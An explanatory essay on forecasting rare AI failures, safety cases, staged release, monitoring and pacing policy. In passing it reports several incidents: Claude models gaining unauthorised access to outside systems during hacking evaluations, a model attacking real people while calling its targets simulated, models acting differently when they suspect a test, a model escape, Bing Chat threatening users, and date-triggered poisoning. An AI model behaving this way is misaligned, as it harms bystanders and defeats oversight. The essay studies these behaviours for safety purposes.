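Some incidents involving Anthropic's models show how much the assumption matters. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, which suggests a rate of about 1 in 120 million. But all four incidents happened in hacking evaluations that one outside partner had built. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had found the first three incidents by scanning about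 141,000 transcripts of hacking evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. That is a rate of about 1 in 47,000, over 2,000 times higher. Both figures are correct, but a developer who used the lower one to predict what would happen in more hacking evaluations would greatly underestimate the rate of such incidents.

### Forecasting failures that tests are too small to find

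A test that records only whether each answer was harmful discards useful information, because a query that the model refused once might get a harmful answer on another try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) therefore measures each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. It then uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to predict the highest ones in a much larger deployment.

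Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. For large n, they found that

−log Q(n) ≈ K/n^k

where K and k are positive constants. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues give each query a score, ψ = −log(−log p), where p is its elicitation probability. They assume that the highest scores follow a standard pattern, the Gumbel tail, in which the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls in a straight line as ψ rises. Rearranging that line gives the power law above. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

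In this invented example, −log₁₀ Q(n) halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

| Number of queries (n) | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Chance that a query at this level gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 in 10 |

A developer who sent 1,000 queries and read one answer to each would almost certainly find nothing wrong. If they measured the elicitation probabilities instead, they would have the first two rows, and could calculate from them that a deployment with 100,000 queries would probably include one that elicits the behavior about one time in ten.

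To test the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of the experiments, they measured the probability that the target model would produce one specific harmful text, because they could calculate this without generating thousands of answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the combinations they tried, including smaller tests, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50.

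An error that large would be far too big in a forecast of pretraining loss, but it doesn't affect the release decision if the forecast is 1 in a billion and the decision threshold is 1 in 1,000. The direction of the error also matters. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Forecasts of how often dangerous queries would occur were better, off by a factor of six or seven on average. Forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average when predicting the chance of at least one harmful answer in a whole deployment. That chance can be high even when no single query reliably gets a harmful answer. If a million queries each have a 1 in a million chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

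Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller but more realistic experiment. They generated many answers to each query and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average error for the worst query fell to a factor of 1.5, though the probabilities were much larger, which leaves less room for error. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

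The method also works when a model misbehaves without a hostile user. In Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions of the kind companies use to adapt a model to a particular job, then gave the model multiple-choice questions. In one example, the model had to choose between creating new policies, which could be a way to gain power, and analyzing existing ones. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 on questions where no instructions in the small test had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

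### When users change or adapt

The largest deployment in these experiments was 1,000 times the size of the test, but going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses is a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think their forecasts could extend that far, since the line on the graph only has to continue a little further. That is plausible, but nobody has checked it at that scale. In one set of experiments, their forecasts were slightly too high and the bias grew the further they extrapolated, though overestimating is at least safer than underestimating.

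A change in the queries themselves would be more serious. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source and did not study what happens when the two differ. In the example above, one query in 100,000 succeeds at least one time in ten. If someone posts such a query online and 10,000 people try it, they can expect at least 1,000 harmful answers, even though the forecast was correct for the original mix of queries.

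Determined attackers study each refusal and adjust the next attempt, so they reach the most dangerous queries much sooner than random sampling would. A developer can imitate them by searching for prompts that make the model fail, but Jones and colleagues point out that this search can find failures too unusual to occur in practice and miss real ones by trying the wrong kinds of prompts.

Ordinary users change their behaviour too. People who find that a new model manages servers well will give it access to more servers, and a test based on last year's conversations would contain few such requests. Small trial releases can correct for this if the developer repeats them often enough.

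### When the model recognises the test

A model can behave differently in tests even if a human can't tell the test queries from real ones. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested could greatly weaken the limit that the rule of three puts on its failure rate. Suppose a model passes 3 million tests but suspects a test in 96% of them, and behaves better in those. Only the other 120,000 tests show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, so the upper limit on its failure rate is 1 in 40,000 instead of 1 in a million. The developer needs to know whether suspicion changes the model's behaviour, because if it doesn't, all 3 million tests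 count.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic provides little or no estimate of this. In the company's audits of Mythos 5.2, investigators read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scored whether its awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. This was so in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The 43% is compatible with AISI's 96%, because a model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. But Anthropic has not reported whether the affected choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made.

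Bad behaviour is still useful evidence of misalignment when the model suspects a test. During an AISI hacking evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, whatever the model writes about being in a simulation. When a model suspects a test, evaluators should therefore discount its good behaviour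 more heavily than its bad behaviour.

### What a safety case for release predicts

Tests alone can't establish a low enough failure rate, so a developer also needs other reasons to expect failures to be rare. A safety case for release, like the documents OpenAI now asks for in training, combines these reasons with the test results. Most of these reasons concern the model's inability to do harm, the safeguards around it or its trustworthiness.

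An *inability* argument is that the model couldn't cause the harm even if it or its user tried. It depends on an upper bound on the model's capabilities, with a margin for the better prompts, tools and fine-tuning that people will add after release. Developers can test this bound more directly than anything else in a safety case, because a capable evaluator can try to make the model succeed. But the argument weakens with each new model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

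A developer whose model is too capable for that argument can point to safeguards such as filters, monitors and restricted access. It then has to predict how often they will all fail together. If a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests and a monitor misses 1% of those that get past the filter, 1 dangerous request in 10,000 succeeds. But a request that gets past the filter may be unusually likely to get past the monitor too, particularly if the developer trained both on similar data. If the monitor misses 30% of the requests that the filter missed, about 1 in 330 succeeds. Butler and Finelli described the same problem with voting programs.

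The argument from *trustworthiness* is that the model wouldn't cause the harm even if nothing prevented it. This depends on good behaviour in tests carrying over to untested situations, including those where the model has reason to think nobody is watching. Earlier experiments gave reason to doubt that it does, because a model that answered standard questions normally could give misaligned answers when a user mentioned a fishing trip.

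In its report, Anthropic draws a related distinction between severe misalignment that affects the model's behaviour everywhere and severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. It argues that the first kind is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, based partly on experience with earlier models and partly on its alignment tests. For the second kind, it argues instead that the expected harm is low. The distinction is reasonable, because a sample of tests is likely to find a problem that is present everywhere but unlikely to find one that depends on an unknown cue.

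### What outside reviewers concluded

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. But it considered several of the supporting claims weak and worried that the model's awareness of being tested had made the alignment tests less informative. METR would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence helped in deciding whether to keep the model available, but developers can't have it when first deciding whether to release a model.

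Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic's August report, as a best guess, that the risk from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

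The review was relatively lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. A longer investigation might have found more evidence for the safeguards, or more problems with them.

If their judgment is right, Anthropic's safety case depended mostly on what its models could not do, and that argument weakens as models improve. There were already signs of this in another area, automated R&D. For a separate review in November, Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data about how much AI was speeding up its research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning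 threshold.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

METR accepted conclusions whose supporting arguments it found weak. The same combination is a problem for anyone who reads a very small probability in a safety case, because the argument behind the number may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to take this into account, using the safety of particle accelerators as their main example. The overall probability of harm is

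P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

where "sound" and "flawed" refer to the argument. Suppose that a safety case puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is about 1 in 91,000. The possibility of a mistake accounts for roughly ten times as much of the risk as the number in the safety case.

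| Chance of harm if the argument is sound | Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of harm if it is flawed | Overall chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a million | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9,900 |

Making the original argument 1,000 times stronger, as in the second row, barely changes the result. Reducing the chance of a flaw to 0.1% through careful checking helps much more. So the last two terms of the formula set the lowest risk that a developer can credibly claim in a safety case.

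A flaw rate of 1% seems optimistic for AI at present. METR found weaknesses in the reports on Opus 4.6 and on the July models. METR (2026) also judged that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise it. Such weaknesses don't always make the conclusion wrong, and METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk more than once. But when an argument is flawed, the reader has to rely on the remaining evidence, which might support a probability of 1 in 1,000 or a much worse one.

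Some flaws also lie outside the part of the argument that reviewers examine. Anthropic ran its hacking evaluations without the safeguards that protect its released models. Isolating the tests as planned would have prevented the models from attacking outside systems, but the network was misconfigured. Better measurements of the models' skill would not have revealed that mistake.

Besides checking the argument, a developer can build a second argument with different weak points. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. Independence is again hard to achieve, because both arguments may rely on the same tests. The remaining option is to limit the damage if the argument is wrong.

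### Releasing a model in stages

A developer that releases a model to a few users first, watches for failures and withdraws it when one appears needs a much less accurate forecast. Let r be the share of failures that the developer notices, f the number of failures a day and t the number of days it takes to respond. The number of failures before the model is offline is then about

1/r + f × t

The term 1/r is the average number of failures until the developer notices one, and f × t is the number that happen while the developer responds.

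Suppose a model fails once in a million uses, the developer notices one failure in ten, and the response takes two and a half hours. About ten failures happen before the developer notices one, whether the model is used a million or a billion times a day. During the response, about 100 more happen at a billion uses a day, but probably none in a trial with a million. The trial therefore reduces the harm by a factor of about 11, even though the forecast is no better.

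Two and a half hours is a realistic response time. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected the September escape within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later, but that the company took another two and a half hours to stop the job. Most of the delay came after detection, so faster detection would have made little difference.

A stage without failures also lets the developer estimate how many failures the next stage could have. After 10 million uses without a failure, the rule of three limits the failure rate to 3 in 10 million, so a next stage of 100 million uses could have up to 30 failures. The same limit applies to any tenfold expansion, as long as the developer notices every failure. If the developer notices only a share r of them, the limit becomes 30/r.

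Thirty insecure pieces of code may be acceptable in exchange for learning how the model behaves. Releasing the model in stages helps far less if a single failure would be a disaster. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone with no evidence beyond the earlier stages should give only a 9% chance that a stage ten times as large as all of them combined will pass without a failure. The developer therefore still needs a strong argument from elsewhere, as it would without stages.

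Staged release works best when early users resemble later ones. OpenAI offers some of its advanced hacking and biology capabilities only to vetted security specialists and researchers, through its Daybreak and Rosalind programmes. Vetting directly reduces the risk of misuse, but it also means that an absence of misuse among these users would be poor evidence about what would happen if anyone could have access.

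The earliest stage, when only a company's own staff use a model, may not be the safest either. At OpenAI, a model at this stage can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI therefore requires tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model before it leaves the research environment, and another review before public release. Anthropic's report similarly argues that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through external use. Certifying a model only at public release would be too late to guard against a catastrophe from internal use.

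### Monitoring after release

A record with no observed failures is weaker evidence of safety when monitoring misses more failures. If a developer notices a share r of failures, then n uses without a *noticed* failure support an upper bound of 3/(rn) on the failure rate. When r falls from 100% to 10%, the developer needs ten times as many uses to support the same bound.

Estimating r is difficult because nobody has a list of the failures that monitors missed. Anthropic's first search for hacking incidents overlooked some transcripts that turned out to involve internet access. The company identified these in August 2026, while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them, from January. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found all four known incidents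 again, which is encouraging, but four is a small sample for estimating r.

Developers can also replay past failures to see whether a new monitor catches them. OpenAI did this with cases where a model had pursued misaligned actions during internal use. The new system caught considerably more of them, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be of low severity. A replay measures r only for failures already found, so the share caught is probably lower for unfamiliar ones.

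An estimate of r may not carry over to the next model. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A developer that relies on monitoring to justify a release should therefore measure r again for each new model.

Monitoring can also warn of failures before they happen. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among recent queries and using their power law to estimate how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. If the highest probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the developer can strengthen its filters before anyone obtains a harmful answer. Because the forecast is based on live queries, it changes as users change, which avoids part of the mismatch between tests and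 real use. OpenAI's investigators look for misuse across several accounts, which could reveal an attacker who splits a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions.

### Harms that recall cannot undo

Recalling a model can't take back dangerous instructions that a user has already obtained, so forecasts of such harm must be as accurate as they would be without monitoring. The developer can instead restrict access, for example by blocking a whole area of biology for unvetted users. This would frustrate many harmless researchers, but the developer could then rely on a forecast of how well the filter works, which is easier to test than a forecast of rare failures.

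A developer that publishes a model's parameters can no longer monitor how the model is used or recall it. Users can fine-tune their copies to remove refusals, and fine-tuning may also make a trustworthy model untrustworthy. Filters and access controls on the developer's servers don't apply to those copies. An argument for publishing a model therefore has to rest mainly on the model's inability to cause serious harm, with a large enough margin to cover what people later learn to do with it. A model that escaped with its own parameters would present the same difficulty.

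Recalling a model also doesn't help when the first noticeable failure is the catastrophe. The rule of three treats each use as an independent trial, but every copy of a model has the same parameters. If poisoned documents had taught a model to misbehave after a certain date, all the copies would start to fail on the same day. A year without failures before that date, at a billion uses a day, would give no warning.

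## How to decide when the needed reliability is out of reach

Nobody can yet predict severe failures accurately enough to certify a very capable model as safe, but companies and governments still have to decide what to do with such models. They can start with the decisions for which today's predictions are good enough. For the rest, they need a default choice to follow if the evidence doesn't settle the question.

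The case for acting on partial understanding has three premises:

1. Many decisions that affect safety tolerate large prediction errors.
2. Known regularities are accurate enough for those decisions.
3. Those decisions make a real difference to how AI turns out.

If all three are true, partial empirical understanding already makes AI safer, even without a theory of training.

### Whether important decisions tolerate error

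A high-stakes decision can tolerate large errors in prediction. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled an AI lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, so extra compute for safety has to come from one of the other two. Gan ran the model with a 75% chance that development at full speed ends in catastrophe, and again with a 25% chance. Taking the compute from customers reduced the risk from 75% to 51% in the first case and from 25% to 14% in the second. Both results were within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research. A regulator whose estimate of the danger was off by a factor of three could therefore have made the same choice and still greatly reduced the risk.

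A decision can tolerate errors in some inputs but not in others. In Gan's model, which source of compute is cheaper depends on the cost of delay and on how much safety researchers learn from having more time. The model also assumes that safety research works. If the research results don't carry over to more capable AI systems, much of the reduction disappears.

Decision-makers can partly deal with errors in their inputs by varying each input and measuring more carefully the ones that would change their choice. They can't vary an input they haven't thought of, so they should call a decision tolerant only of the specific errors they tested.

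### Whether known regularities are accurate enough

Developers can already predict loss, learning rates and labelling budgets well enough for the decisions that depend on them. But these predictions rely on patterns measured under particular conditions, and developers keep changing those conditions. For example, training models to reason weakened the link between pretraining loss and capability. Without a theory that explains these patterns, developers can't tell in advance which new method will break which pattern.

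A rule is less exposed to such surprises if it depends on something auditors can measure directly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they use their compute, that an independent auditor verify the figures, and that companies then shift compute from capability research to customers and safety work. In the paper's example, a company initially uses 64% of its compute for capability research. Enforcing a 15% cap on that share requires an auditor to measure compute, but not to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

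Larsen and Dean concede that basic auditing would not withstand companies with a strong motive to cheat. In a supplement on auditing, they argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company under a 15% cap might really be using 21%. That is still about a third of 64%.

The benefit of the cap is harder to predict. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid acceleration in which AI improves AI, by a year. If the delay were only six months, the cap would still have slowed development. The proposal therefore requires compute to be measured accurately, but the prediction of its effect only has to get the direction right, provided a smaller delay would still justify the cap's drawbacks.

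### Whether the tolerant decisions matter

The most serious objection to the argument is that predictions are too weak for the decisions that could lead to catastrophe, such as whether to train or release a model that might escape or help someone build a weapon. Better choices in decisions that can tolerate larger errors, such as setting the learning rate, would be unlikely to prevent a disaster. They might even increase the danger, since good tuning makes capable models cheaper.

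A recent example supports part of this objection. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work, though no incident had prompted it to do so. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

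In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because a company can lose much of its lead through a delay that does little to postpone the danger.

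Another measure that needs no forecast of catastrophe, and may do more, is to wait before using a new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept doing it throughout the period of rapid progress. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests for legislation, would delay it by about two months. These are medians of very wide distributions, but they suggest that some decisions that tolerate inaccurate forecasts matter much more than others.

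Such decisions can also reduce the damage from bad predictions later. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a company's next model is dangerous, and reviewers would approve a dangerous model half the time. The chance of a dangerous release is then 20%. If better training data lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to 20%, the chance of a dangerous release falls to 10%, the same as if reviewers approved dangerous models only a quarter of the time. Better data has this effect only if it makes the model safer and doesn't just improve its test results.

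*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes three things that help people develop AI safely: progress in safety methods, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain development when necessary. Rough predictions can help a lot with safety methods and restraint, by informing choices about data, compute and waiting periods, but they help much less with judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Even the successful policy in Gan's more dangerous world leaves a 51% chance of catastrophe, so the third premise is true only in the modest sense that decisions that tolerate rough predictions can lower the risk.

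### Three defaults

When the premises fail, a decision-maker may be unable to tell whether the probability of harm, p, is above the decision threshold C/L. Suppose the evidence shows only that p lies between p₁ and p₂. There are at least three ways to choose:

- *Evidence of danger first*: proceed unless even the lowest plausible probability, p₁, is above C/L.
- *Evidence of safety first*: hold back unless even the highest plausible probability, p₂, is below C/L.
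- *Smallest maximum regret*, Manski's criterion: compare the worst that each choice could cost.

For the last of these, the regret from proceeding is at most p₂L − C and the regret from holding back is at most C − p₁L. Proceeding has the larger maximum when

(p₁ + p₂)/2 > C/L

so the decision-maker should hold back if the midpoint of the range is above the threshold. The table applies the three defaults to a threshold of 5%.

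| Plausible range for p | Evidence of danger first | Evidence of safety first | Smallest maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 3% | proceed | proceed | proceed |
| 0.1% to 8% | proceed | hold back | proceed |
| 0.1% to 20% | proceed | hold back | hold back |
| 6% to 20% | hold back | hold back | hold back |

People with different defaults agree in the top and bottom rows, where the evidence is good enough, but disagree in the middle rows even though they accept the same evidence. Better predictions narrow the range, but people still decide by their defaults until the whole range lies on one side of the threshold.

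### Asking for firm evidence of danger

Some researchers and politicians want firm evidence of danger before governments restrict AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several examples. In the 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that "the whole idea of estimating the probability of AGI risk is not meaningful". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most things people can.) They reasoned that there are no past data to calibrate such predictions. They also argued against the precautionary principle, and concluded that policymakers should stay noncommittal and not act on speculative estimates.

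California's governor, Gavin Newsom, similarly called for rules based on empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. Seventeen researchers, including Bommasani, made a more limited request for a high standard of evidence when a policy is "highly committal", which leaves room for milder rules.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can check an estimate of an unprecedented catastrophe against past cases. But if no estimate is meaningful, nobody can show that the probability is below the threshold either. The plausible range becomes very wide, and the decision to wait for evidence comes from the default rather than from an estimate. It is reasonable to ask for some evidence about p₂, because people can imagine a catastrophe from almost any new technology, and a rule that counts every imaginable danger would forbid too much. But that doesn't justify treating an unknown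 probability as zero.

### How a high standard can block evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that waiting for evidence can prevent people from getting it, because the companies that regulation would affect hold much of that evidence. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes, so outside researchers could learn little from it. Companies also have legal reasons not to write down what they know. Casper and colleagues quote advice to businesses that an engineer's email about a possible flaw may help an opponent in court.

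Evidence is also scarcer for some dangers than for others. Researchers can easily test whether a model makes openly prejudiced statements, but subtler bias is harder to measure, and AI's effects on society are harder still. For unprecedented disasters, a good record can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the 1986 disaster, and Casper and colleagues think this record was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. By the calculation behind the rule of three, nine successes rule out only failure rates above 28% with 95% confidence.

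Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used demands for more evidence to delay regulation for years. Casper and colleagues think the same could happen with AI. They point out that five of the seventeen researchers who asked for a high standard of evidence had industry affiliations that their article did not disclose. Those affiliations are a reason to examine the argument closely, but they don't show that it is wrong.

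Casper and colleagues propose separating two kinds of rules. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with AI, for example by banning a kind of release. *Process* rules limit how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing evidence. If a process rule covers the wrong company, the result is usually unnecessary paperwork.

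Casper and colleagues list 15 such rules and measures. In February 2025, the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI safety institute. They answer the objection that these rules would burden developers by saying that large companies had already promised to do the most demanding ones. They accept that the information might lead to stricter laws later, but say this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers.

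This is a strong answer to anyone who opposes reporting rules because evidence is lacking. It is a much weaker argument for a ban, and Casper and colleagues don't use it to argue for one. Bommasani and colleagues also favour incident reporting and a registry, though they don't specify what regulators should do. The two groups could therefore agree on most process rules and still disagree about whether to stop a training run.

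### Putting the burden on whoever proceeds

Under the opposite default, a developer has to show that its model is safe enough before going ahead. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers be able to explain why they consider their systems safe enough to develop or deploy. Some companies have accepted a version of this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies that set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are insufficient.

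In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) argues for precaution on the grounds that too much regulation would do minuscule harm compared with too little. Grace also doubts the common worry that a pause might become permanent, because people would be unlikely to give up something so useful forever. If Grace is right, C is small and mostly recoverable, so the threshold C/L is very low and even a modest probability of disaster justifies stopping.

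In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks that stopping would do much more harm. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose great benefits in medicine and science. Amodei also rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, and thinks developers can make the risks "very small" through the right choices, though they need to slow down to do so.

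Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei mostly asserts this instead of arguing for it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that good management and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence.

Amodei and Lifland are unusually clear about their defaults. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Lifland wants nobody to develop existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. If the evidence stayed unclear for years, Anthropic would continue under Amodei's rule, but nobody would build existentially dangerous AI under Lifland's. Lifland makes one exception. If attempts at an international agreement fail and China is determined to race, Lifland thinks the United States should continue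 as slowly as it can without losing.

### The Trinity test and the risk from rivals

Before the Trinity test in 1945, the first nuclear explosion, physicists calculated that it was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. Most of the remaining risk probably came from the possibility that the calculations were wrong. Some people who work on AI safety doubt that any safety case for AI will be as reliable as those calculations. If a safety case is much more likely to contain a mistake, it may never be enough on its own to show that the probability of disaster is low enough to justify releasing a frontier model.

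They expect companies to weigh an imperfect safety case against the benefits of going ahead, including the chance of keeping a less careful rival from getting there first. They find this disturbing, but would prefer a careful argument about the benefits to a chief executive's impression that the company has done enough. Others in the same debate thought a good safety case might reduce the risk from very powerful models to between 1% and 5%. They called that level of risk horrifying, but perhaps worth accepting if a war were about to start.

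The risk from a rival's model can change whether a company should release its own. Suppose a careful company's model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a rival's model has a 10% chance. If the careful company doesn't release its model, the risk is 10% × q, where q is the probability that the rival releases. If releasing first would prevent the rival's release, the careful company should do so when q is above 20%. But if the rival would release its model either way, releasing first only adds another risk. The decision therefore depends on predicting how the rival will act as well as how dangerous the models are.

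This argument is also easy to abuse, because every company can believe it is the careful one. If three companies each proceed for this reason and each model has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 14%.

*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) applies the reasoning about rivals to the timing of a pause. Alexander would prefer a global pause, but if that fails, wants companies that take alignment seriously to pause together for as long as their lead over the next company allows. Alexander thinks they should start at the last possible moment, when very advanced AI can help with alignment research. This plan needs precise predictions. A company that overestimates a six-month lead by two months will still be working on safety when its rival releases a dangerous model, and a company that misjudges its own model may pause too late.

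In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) replies that a company can pause alone for a limited time and resume if nobody follows. Irving also doubts that companies would keep a promise to pause under certain conditions, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what others were doing, which companies seldom do.

### The case against pacing by safety cases

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "pacing" AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of capability is developed. One popular approach requires a company to make a safety case, a convincing argument that a model will not cause harm or escape control. If outside auditors are not convinced, the company has to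 halt development until it answers their concerns.

Westover (2026) opposes this method in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published on 30 November by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Westover imagines a magic box that perfectly predicts whether releasing a model would cause direct harm. Westover argues that blocking only the releases predicted to cause direct harm would still be a mistake, because spies could steal a company's algorithms or an unreleased model and use them elsewhere.

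Blocking releases might also slow development too late. Westover compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. A company therefore has to widen the margin it uses for training runs by the progress it will make while it is stopping. If a dangerous skill rises by one point a month and securing the company against foreign spies takes nine months, the margin has to be nine points wider, however accurate the forecasts are.

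Westover thinks pausing early has another advantage, because rivals have little reason to believe a company that promises to stop later. Pausing now, at a sacrifice, is more convincing and leaves more time to negotiate. Westover also worries that if auditors block a company whenever its models behave badly, the company will avoid the releases and hacking tests that might reveal bad behaviour. The public would then know less about what the models can do.

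Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. There is no mature science of risk assessment for AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who specialise in other industries' safety cases, likewise call the debate about safety cases for frontier AI "nascent" in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, and companies would press them hard to approve. Westover expects "safetywashing", in which companies carry on as dangerously as before but with official approval.

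Approval from auditors under such pressure would be weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose one model in five is unsafe, and auditors approve 95% of the safe models and 70% of the unsafe ones. About 16% of the approved models are then unsafe, compared with 20% of all models. If governments relax their other precautions because of the approval, the audit could easily do more harm than good.

Westover also admits that pacing by safety cases might fail in the opposite way, by pausing for too long, which could delay the benefits of AI or let an adversary build it first. Either failure is possible if nobody can make a compelling case, because strict auditors would block every dangerous model and lenient ones would block almost none. Westover predicts that auditors would be lenient, a claim about how institutions behave that is plausible but has little direct evidence so far.

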